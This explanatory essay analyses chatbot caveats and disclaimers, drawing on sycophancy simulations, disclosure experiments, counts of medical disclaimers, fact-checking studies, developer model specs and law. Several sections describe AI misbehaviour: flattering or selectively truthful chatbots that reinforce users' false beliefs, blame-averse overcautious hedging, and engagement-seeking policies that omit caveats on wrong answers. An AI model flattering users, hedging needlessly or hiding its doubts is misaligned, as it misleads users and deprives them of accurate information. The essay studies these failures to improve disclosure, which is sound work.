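The naive user assumes the chatbot never flatters. For this user, each report has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and a lead of 12 reports for one side is enough for 99% confidence. Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic delusional spiral if the user ever becomes 99% confident of the false answer. They ran 10,000 conversations at each level of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

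With an impartial chatbot, a naive user reaches that point only through bad luck, in fewer than 1% of conversations. The rate rises with π and reaches 50% when the chatbot always flatters, because the user's first opinion is as likely to be false as true and the chatbot reinforces it either way. A chatbot that makes up evidence without regard to the user's opinion causes fewer spirals than a flattering one at every level above zero, because its errors don't systematically reinforce the user's earlier beliefs.

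Chandra and colleagues then tested two remedies. One was a factual chatbot, which can choose which facts to report but cannot invent any. The other was an informed user, who knows how flattery works but has to estimate π from the conversation, starting with every value equally likely.

| Chatbot | User | Levels of flattery with significantly more spirals than an impartial chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| May invent evidence | Naive | 0.1 and above |
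| Reports only true evidence | Naive | 0.1 and above |
| May invent evidence | Informed | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Reports only true evidence | Informed | 0.2 and above |

Both remedies lowered the rate, but neither eliminated the problem. A chatbot that states only facts can still choose which facts to present. When the user's opinion is false, an impartial chatbot supports it 40% of the time, while a flattering chatbot that states only facts finds at least one true piece of evidence for it 64% of the time.

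### Why knowing about flattery helps only partly

An informed user gives agreement less weight. If the chatbot flatters half the time, it supports a true opinion in 80% of its replies and a false one in 70%, so agreement has a likelihood ratio of only 1.14. Disagreement keeps its ratio of 1.5 in the other direction, because a chatbot that can invent evidence never disagrees when it is flattering. One contradiction therefore slightly outweighs three agreements. With no contradictions, a user who knew the flattery rate would need 35 agreements instead of 12 to become 99% sure.

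Bayes' rule also limits how often an informed user becomes confident in a falsehood. If users start at even odds and understand the chatbot correctly, their chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood is at most 1 in 99. If a user is unsure about π, this limit applies to the average over the values they consider possible, so the rate can be higher at some levels of flattery if it is lower at others.

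In the simulation, when the chatbot could invent evidence, moderate flattery was the most dangerous for informed users. Above a flattery level of 0.6, the rate of spirals declined because constant agreement made the flattery easy to detect. At lower levels, the chatbot looks much like an honest one talking to a user who happens to be right. The user can't simply ignore it, because its replies contain some information about the truth. Chandra and colleagues compare this to the prosecutor in Bayesian persuasion, who gets more convictions even though the judge knows the prosecutor's policy.

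Among informed users, the factual chatbot caused more spirals than the one that invented evidence. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truth is harder to detect. The factual chatbot's agreement also deserves more weight, because it has to find real support and can do so more often for true opinions. Even if it always flatters, it is 1.31 times as likely to agree with a true opinion as with a false one.

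The standard disclaimer, "AI can make mistakes," doesn't describe this danger. Readers may think it means random errors, which tend to cancel out over a long conversation, and so may take 20 agreeing replies as strong evidence. "This chatbot tends to agree with you" would be more useful, though the simulation suggests it would still leave some users exposed.

The simulated users have no other source of information, and Chandra and colleagues chose the numbers to be plausible rather than to match any chatbot. Real cases show the same pattern of agreement. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained signs of flattery. The researchers selected the logs because of the harm, so the figure doesn't show how often flattery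 leads to delusion. Chandra and colleagues also mention two widely reported cases in which users came to suspect the chatbot was flattering them and spiralled anyway.

Learning the correct answers can help people tell a helpful model from an unhelpful one, which suspicion alone does not do. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a language model. Depending on the group, the model argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they sided with a consistently helpful model 67% of the time and with a consistently unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people had not learned which kind of model they had. Trust was usually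 high at first and fell only after evidence of errors. A general disclaimer might lower that initial trust, but it would also lower trust in helpful models.

### Disclosing a conflict of interest

A disclaimer can also disclose a motive, as when a financial adviser reveals a commission. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that such disclosures can leave listeners worse off. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment, which involved 147 students. Some estimated the value of six jars of coins after seeing each for about ten seconds from a metre away. They received advice from other students, who had examined the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30.

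The estimators always earned more for accurate estimates, and so did one group of advisers. Two other groups of advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. The estimators learned about this incentive for only one of those two groups, from a note in large bold type under the advice. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high estimates, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed |
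|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure made the advice $4.00 higher. The estimators moved further from the advice, but not significantly (p = 0.11), and their errors grew significantly. They earned less and the advisers earned more, though neither difference was quite significant.

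Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount their advice, as biased senders do in models of cheap talk. They may also feel that a warning gives them moral permission to mislead. Their 2011 paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, reports further experiments on both mechanisms.

The coin jars were a flawed test because people tended to underestimate their value. Inflated advice was therefore sometimes closer to the truth, and discounting it could make an estimate worse. With disclosure, the average estimate was almost exactly right, although individual estimates were further off than without it. Cain's follow-up with 261 people used house prices, which participants could judge better. The houses had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000, and disclosure raised the average advice of advisers with a conflict of interest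 from $236,137 to $255,394. This time listeners discounted the advice significantly, but Cain reports that disclosure had similar effects on earnings to those in the coin-jar study.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review three later experiments that instead favour disclosure. It reduced bias when listeners got feedback and advisers could build reputations (Koch and Schmidt), when listeners could punish bad advice (Church and Kuang), and when advisers worked under a norm of putting clients first (Sah). Cain and Banker object that these experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. Cain is defending his own results, but the objection seems relevant to chatbots. A chatbot that recommends a sponsor's product may be giving good advice, so one recommendation rarely exposes a bias.

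In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

Not all of this carries over to AI. A chatbot has no reason to feel licensed by a warning, but its developers might feel less pressure to prevent mistakes once they have put a disclaimer under every answer. This is a guess, because the experiments tested individual advisers. Cain and Banker also describe a "burden of disclosure", in which people follow advice they distrust because rejecting it would seem to insult the adviser. This pressure weakens when people can ignore the advice unobserved, as chatbot users can by closing the window.

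Insufficient discounting is more likely to carry over, because it depends on the listener. Cain describes an unpublished experiment in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States. They first saw a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that the source wanted their answers to be too high, others that it wanted them too low, and others that the figure was random. Another group read a vague notice, modelled on those in the financial industry, that the source "may have been trying" to influence them. The suggested figures strongly affected the answers, and none of the warnings made a significant difference. A chatbot's answer could similarly influence users who have read the disclaimer beneath it.

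### How common medical disclaimers still are

Researchers have counted disclaimers most often in medicine, and their results depend heavily on what they count. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* found that models from 2022 included a statement that they were not a doctor in 26.3% of answers to 500 medical questions. That share fell to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

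The rate clearly fell among the models tested, but the size of the fall depends on which models were included. The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, and one 2024 model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, included the statement in 57.2% of its answers. The study also reports a fall for medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is doubtful because the same study found rates between 26% and 69% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which would put the average of the four 2025 models at about 10%.

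Advice to see a professional has not disappeared in the same way. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) gave four models 227 real patients' questions in July 2025, and 97% of the answers indicated that the patient should consult a professional. All four models gave stronger referrals for more urgent cases, so the strength of a referral gave patients some information about urgency.

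Two smaller studies used broader definitions of a disclaimer or different tasks. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* found health disclaimers in 83% of answers to written questions about back pain but in only 28% of answers about images. ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet included disclaimers in every answer to the written questions and in none of their answers about images. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* tested older models on X-rays of children's hips and found disclaimers in 97% of GPT-4o's answers. The study of declining disclaimers had found them in fewer than 12% of GPT-4o's answers about mammograms.

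| Source | Task | What it counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Systematic Analysis*, 2025 models | Medical questions | Not-a-doctor statement | 1% |
| Reis and colleagues | Patients' questions | Advice to see a professional | 97% |
| *Discordance* | Back pain, text | Health disclaimer | 83% |
| *Discordance* | Back pain, images | Health disclaimer | 28% |
| *Potential and Pitfalls* | Hip X-rays | Statement that the model can't diagnose | 60% to 97% |

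The study of declining disclaimers used the models through developer APIs, as did Reis and colleagues, and Flathers and colleagues in their study of mental health answers. Counts of disclaimers made this way leave out the permanent notice that people may also see on a chatbot's website.

Whether the missing disclaimers matter depends on what users could learn from them. In the study of declining disclaimers, more accurate models included them less often in answers about medical images (a correlation of −0.64). A disclaimer was therefore a sign of a weaker model, as in the case where unreliable chatbots use it most. It could have helped users a little in choosing between models, but not in deciding which of a chosen model's answers to doubt.

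## What disclosure rules follow

Counting disclaimers shows how often a chatbot adds them, but not whether they help users make decisions. The models and experiments suggest five rules that would make caveats more useful. Each has a gap that a careless or self-interested developer could exploit.

### Add a caveat only when it can improve a decision

A caveat has no value to a user if it doesn't shift their belief enough to change what they do, and it draws attention away from caveats that matter. This suggests models should leave out warnings about trivial risks and hedges on well-founded answers.

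One of OpenAI's examples concerns hashes, the fixed-length codes that computers calculate from a text. A user asks for the hash of "hello", which appears in many programming tutorials. If the model recalls the right code, OpenAI prefers a plain answer and counts adding "If I remember correctly" as a minor fault. For the hash of "gremlin", which the model hasn't memorized, OpenAI wants the model to say it isn't sure and recommend a dedicated tool. Giving a wrong code is a violation even if the model hedges with "I believe it's". A hash with one wrong character is useless and the tool is easy to run, so a guess is worth acting on only if it is almost certain to be right.

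The rule must require caveats to improve the user's decisions, not just change them. The blame-averse developer's caveats stop the user from acting on 750 of 1,000 answers, but on average the user gains nothing from them. Under the selective policy, each caveat prevents an average loss of 1.2, which is what the user would lose by acting on an answer that is right 45% of the time.

A model that follows this rule also has to guess what is at stake. Suppose it leaves caveats off all its answers about films because mistakes about films rarely matter. A user with a large bet on one of these answers may take the missing caveat as a sign of confidence. The model could avoid this by asking what the answer is for, but that would be tiresome for other users. OpenAI has a similar rule for unclear requests, which tells the model to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience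 of a question.

### Keep doubt about the answer apart from legal notices

A developer's lawyers may want a notice on some answers regardless of how confident the model is. If the notice uses the same words the model uses to express doubt, users can't tell whether they are reading a legal notice or a warning that the answer is uncertain.

Suppose the model in the worked example writes "please check this with a professional" on all 300 doubtful answers, and the lawyers' rule adds the same sentence to half of the 700 confident ones. Answers with the sentence are then right 72% of the time. The user with a threshold of 0.75 rejects all 650 of them and gets an average of 0.28 per answer across all 1,000, half the 0.56 that selective caveats alone would provide. If the lawyers' notice is worded differently from the model's caveat, the user can ignore the notice and still get 0.56.

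Blackwell's theorem implies that separating the legal notice from the hedge never hurts a Bayesian user, whatever the stakes, because one sentence used for both is a garbling of the two separate ones, which means it adds no information to them. A user who takes the notice literally might still reject any answer that contains it, so the notice should go outside the answer, in a fixed place on the screen.

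The rule doesn't ensure that the remaining caveats reflect the model's confidence. A developer worried about blame could move its standard notice to the bottom of the screen and still train the model to add "I'm not certain" to high-confidence answers.

### State graded confidence

Unlike a yes-or-no caveat, a caveat with several grades lets users with different stakes each set their own threshold. But it doesn't protect them from the blame-averse developer, whose stated 75% and 95% are accurate but not useful.

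The rule also assumes that people use the extra detail well. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested this assumption on fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025). They asked which statements an AI model should classify as true or false on its own, which it should leave to people, and how much those people should be told about its confidence.

Let x be the AI's calibrated probability that a statement is true, and V(x) the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see x. Someone who always followed the AI would be right with probability

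max(x, 1 − x)

If V is convex, showing people the exact probability works at least as well as any vaguer message. Where V(x) is below max(x, 1 − x), people do worse than the AI would alone, so letting the AI decide those cases increases accuracy. A Bayesian who knew the probabilities were calibrated would never do worse than the AI, because they could always copy it.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability a message conveys. Differences in wording would break this assumption, so the researchers used numbers for every message.

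In July 2024, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, of which about 65% were true. They saw GPT-4o's probability that each statement was true, which the researchers had adjusted to match how often such statements were true, and they could search the web. Each correct classification earned 35 cents, and greater accuracy improved their chances in a $20 lottery.

People were right 73.5% of the time and the AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, but they did well on different statements. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by copying the AI. V was approximately convex, so the best policy was to let the AI decide the confident cases and show people its exact probability on the rest.

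In September 2024, the researchers tested this policy and four others on 2,000 new participants. The table also includes the accuracy of the AI alone.

| Who decides | What people see | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| People | Only the overall share of true statements | 68.9% |
| People | The AI's exact probability | 72.3% |
| People | One of three probabilities (24%, 57% or 81%) | 72.5% |
| AI | – | 73.3% |
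| AI on confident cases, people on the rest | Only the share of true statements among the rest | 74.7% |
| AI on confident cases, people on the rest | The AI's exact probability | 74.9% |

Showing people the AI's probability raised their accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. Showing it in three levels worked as well as giving the exact figure, which suggests that a developer can use a simple scale. But the participants saw numbers rather than words such as "uncertain", so a developer would still have to test its wording.

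Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about added another 2.6 points. With those cases decided, showing people the AI's probabilities for the remaining statements made no significant difference. Those probabilities were all fairly close to 50%, so people could learn little from them.

### Why people did worse than the AI when it was confident

People under-responded to the AI's probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this was almost entirely because people trusted their own judgement too much, and that they gave the AI's figure about the right weight. Participants were wrong 16% of the time when they were certain a statement was true, and 29% of the time when they were certain it was false. An optimal rule for combining each person's judgement with the AI's probability would have avoided at least 7.7% of their mistakes. Attributing the under-response to overconfidence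 requires assuming, among other things, that the researchers' measures of effort capture how much people learned from their own searches.

People also made less effort when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a probability of 100% than when it gave 50%, but this had little effect on the quality of their own information. Full disclosure is therefore the best policy for this task. In other experiments that Agarwal and colleagues cite, similar effects were strong enough that less precise AI advice led to better decisions, so a developer would have to measure V for its own users before assuming that full disclosure is best for them.

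The researchers also consider exaggerating the AI's confidence to offset the under-response, but they point out that the benefit might wear off once people learned the figures were no longer calibrated. An exaggerated caveat would have the same problem, and it would also mislead anyone who already responded correctly.

The case for full disclosure carries over to chatbots more easily than the case for automation does. A website can let an AI label a statement as false, but a chatbot can't decide for a dizzy user whether to see a doctor. The nearest equivalent is an answer with no caveat, which the user can still reject. The fact-checkers also had a link to a web search and knew that the AI's figures were calibrated. Chatbot users who can't check an answer may instead trust it too much. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, people agreed with 81% of unhedged answers from a system that was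 right half the time.

Measuring success by the share of correct answers also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If calling a false statement true did far more damage than calling a true one false, the AI would need to be more confident before it decided alone that a statement was true.

Better models reduce the need for human judgement, so they should hedge on fewer answers. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o, the best policy would leave a much smaller but still substantial share of statements to people. That policy would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

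### Publish the hedging policy and audit it

Few users see enough checked answers to learn a model's hedging policy from experience. If the developer publishes the policy, users don't have to guess what the model's caveats mean, and outsiders can object when the model doesn't follow the policy.

The developer should publish its written caveat policy together with measurements of how often the model adds a caveat to right answers and how often to wrong ones. A Bayesian user needs both rates to update on a caveat, and a policy such as "hedge when uncertain" doesn't give them. The developer should measure the rates again after each change to the model.

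An auditor also needs a standard. One candidate is decision calibration, which Tang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration*, use to model when people can safely act on a forecast. Let f be the stated probability that an answer is right, and let Y be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The forecasts are decision-calibrated if, for every user and every action a,

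E[Y − f | the user's best action given f is a] = 0

The auditor groups the answers by what a user who believed the forecasts would do, then checks that the average forecast in each group equals the share of right answers. A user with a threshold of 0.75 has two groups, the answers the user would act on and the rest.

Decision calibration is less demanding than ordinary calibration, which checks every stated probability separately. Suppose a chatbot randomly labels half of its confident answers 99% and the other half 91%, when 95% of each half are right. Both labels are wrong, but they average 95%, and the user with a 75% threshold correctly acts on all these answers. A user with a 97% threshold would act only on the answers labelled 99%, even though just 95% of those are right. The chatbot is decision-calibrated for the first user but not for the second, so an auditor has to decide whose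 stakes to include.

Tang and colleagues prove that users who act on decision-calibrated forecasts have no swap regret. This means that they couldn't do better on average with a rule such as "whenever the forecast tells me to act, I'll do nothing instead". If the forecasts miss the standard by at most ε, the possible improvement is at most

2 × L × (number of actions) × ε

where L is the most that a user's payoff can change per unit of change in the outcome. In the worked example, L is 4 and there are two actions, so an error of 0.01 could cost the user no more than 0.16 per answer.

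The blame-averse developer passes this test. If the user acts only on the answers labelled 95%, the forecasts are correct on average both for those answers and for the ones labelled 75%. The user has no regret, because switching to another action in either group wouldn't help. But they still do no better than they would without caveats. Tang and colleagues point out that a constant forecast equal to the average outcome would also pass.

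Decision calibration thus makes messages credible without making them useful. Tang and colleagues developed it for a sender who wants to influence its receivers, and their algorithm finds the decision-calibrated forecasts that serve the sender best. With one receiver, the algorithm learns from a limited set of past cases, yet the sender does as well as one that knows all the relevant probabilities and uses the same class of forecasts.

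An auditor could test how useful a chatbot's caveats are by comparing what users gain from them with what they would gain from seeing the model's own confidence. In the worked example, the selective policy delivers all of the possible gain and the blame-averse policy delivers none. But a model whose confidence is nearly useless could still get a perfect score, because the test compares the caveats only with what the model could have reported. The auditor therefore also needs to compare the caveats with the correct answers.

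### Report missed errors as well as false alarms

A developer can make a bad caveat policy look good by reporting only its false alarms (right answers with a caveat) or only its missed errors (wrong answers without one).

| Hedging policy | False alarms (share of right answers) | Missed errors (share of wrong answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Selective | 16.9% | 17.5% |
| Blame-averse | 70.3% | 6.3% |
| Engagement-seeking | 12.5% | 38.9% |
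| Blanket disclaimer | 100% | 0% |
| No caveats | 0% | 100% |
| Models in *Wrong with Confidence* | 11.1% | 75.3% |

The selective policy looks worse than the blame-averse one if we count only missed errors, and worse than the engagement-seeking one if we count only false alarms. The measured models have the fewest false alarms of any policy that uses caveats, but only because they rarely hedge.

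With both rates, users can work out what the caveats are worth to them. Let p be the share of all answers that are right, h the false-alarm rate and m the missed-error rate. A user who gains 1 from a right answer and acts only on answers without a caveat gets

p × (1 − h) − (1 − p) × m × (loss from a wrong answer)

For the selective policy and a loss of 3, this is 0.665 − 0.105 = 0.56 per answer. Few people would do this calculation themselves, but a hospital or consumer organisation could do it for them.

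Rates averaged across topics can still mislead. Suppose the 700 confident answers in the worked example are all about history and the 300 doubtful ones are all about medicine. If the developer adds a caveat to every medical answer, the two rates are the same as under the selective policy. But someone who already knows that the model is worse at medicine learns nothing from the caveat, because it is a blanket disclaimer within that topic. The developer should therefore report both rates for each topic.

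Reporting both rates would also show whether a change in the number of caveats is an improvement. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update to GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". The note describes the change as a response to user feedback and gives no figures for right and wrong answers. The update helped users if it mainly removed caveats from right answers, but if it removed them from wrong answers as well, conversations became smoother while the model flagged fewer of its errors.

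These rates depend on the questions the auditor asks. Exam questions have known answers, but people ask chatbots about their own symptoms and contracts, and the correct answers to those questions may never be known. A developer that picks the test questions could favor those on which its model hedges well, so the auditor should choose the questions.

### What developers' own rules require

OpenAI comes close to the first rule in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec by asking models to express uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does. A blanket disclaimer would satisfy neither that instruction nor another in the same document, to avoid "excessive qualifications" when a question has no real moral ambiguity.

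OpenAI's honesty rules count deliberately withholding information as a lie if the information would materially change the user's understanding. A separate rule forbids a model to steer users towards its own agenda, including by "selective emphasis". A model that hid doubts to keep people chatting would break these rules. When the side effects of advice are extensive, the model should summarise the main ones first and offer the rest on request, a form of layered disclosure.

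Excess caution is harder to rule out. One of the same document's three aims is to protect OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm", which is also the blame-averse developer's motive. The document doesn't tell models to add caveats for this reason, but the company has an interest in caution that users don't fully share.

OpenAI only partly follows the rule on graded confidence. It wants its models to say "I don't know" when they have no leading guess, and "I think" or "it might be" when they have one that could well be wrong, but not to use percentages by default. This default is reasonable while nobody has checked whether the percentages are accurate, because a precise but wrong number could be worse than a vague phrase. It becomes harder to defend once a developer has measured how often a model's answers are right at each level of confidence.

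OpenAI ranks its rule on uncertainty as a guideline, the lowest level of authority, so the context of a conversation can override it without an explicit instruction. Only explicit instructions can override the honesty rule. A company that builds an app on OpenAI's models can therefore ask for more or fewer caveats. Its users may never see that instruction, and the published policy describes only the default.

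OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the Model Spec in August 2026. Users can't tell from a general statement about a model's limits which of its answers to doubt.

In Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Askell and colleagues write that the risks of Claude being unhelpful or overcautious are "just as real" to the company as the risks of it being harmful or dishonest. They also want Claude to be calibrated and non-deceptive. The blame-averse policy is calibrated if that means only that stated confidence matches results over many answers, but not if it means that Claude should express its actual confidence in each answer. The policy states 75% on 450 answers in which the model's confidence is 95%. Requiring Claude to express its actual confidence in each answer would protect users much better.

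OpenAI and Anthropic both publish their rules, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for a clear public framework for how AI should behave. But publishing a rule does not prove that the models follow it, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well they follow it, and Anthropic publishes an evaluation of Claude's adherence to its constitution.

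These are steps towards an audit, although the developers are testing their own models. Testers would also have to look at many answers together, because each of the blame-averse chatbot's caveats might seem sensible on its own.

### What the law requires

Laws on AI notices mostly require a notice to be present and easy to see. Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, providers must design systems that interact directly with people to tell them they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. California's Senate Bill 243, passed in 2025, requires companion chatbots that a reasonable person might mistake for a human to give a clear notice that they are AI. Users known to be minors must also get a reminder at least every three hours of a continuing conversation. These notices may prevent serious misunderstandings about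 whether a user is talking to a human, but they are the same whether an answer is right or wrong.

California's Assembly Bill 3030, passed in 2024, applies to clinics and other health providers that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters. Each message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. The disclaimer must appear at the beginning of a letter or email and throughout an online chat. The instructions make it more useful than a bare "see a doctor" because they give the patient a way to follow the advice.

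The law exempts messages that a licensed health professional has read and reviewed. If reviewers catch some of the AI's mistakes, the disclaimer is informative, because a message without it is more likely to be right than one with it. But a clinician who approved every message at a glance would remove the disclaimer without removing any errors. Clinics can also add the disclaimer to reviewed messages to be safe, which would make it uninformative.

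General consumer protection law focuses more on what people end up believing. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, the US Federal Trade Commission considers a claim or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and likely to affect their choices. The second condition resembles the rule that a caveat matters only if it can change a decision. A small disclaimer doesn't necessarily excuse a misleading overall impression. The Commission wrote this standard for commercial practices such as advertising, and it is less clear how it would apply to a chatbot that hedges too often or too rarely across millions of answers.

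The EU also has a voluntary code of practice that helps developers of the most powerful models show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the encyclopedia article *Model specification (artificial intelligence)*, the code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They commit to provide a specification of how they intend a model to operate, including its principles, how it ranks them, and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). This covers part of the rule on publishing a policy, but a developer could meet the commitment by documenting a policy of blanket disclaimers.

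The table shows which rules a developer could satisfy by putting the same notice on every answer. It includes AILuminate, the safety benchmark that accepts some kinds of advice only with a disclaimer.

| Rule | Could an identical notice on every answer satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's rule on uncertainty | No |
| Anthropic's rule on calibration | No, if it applies to each answer |
| AILuminate's rule on advice | Yes |
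| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes |
| California Senate Bill 243 | Yes |
| California Assembly Bill 3030 | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Yes, if the developer documents it |

The only rules a blanket notice can't satisfy are the developers' own, which they can change at any time. Legislators could require developers to report false alarms and missed errors by topic, but they would first have to decide who chooses the questions and who judges the answers. A simpler option is to make the notice depend on a fact that varies between answers and that an inspector can check, as California does with a clinician's review. For a chatbot, that fact could be whether the model has compared its answer with a source the user can open.
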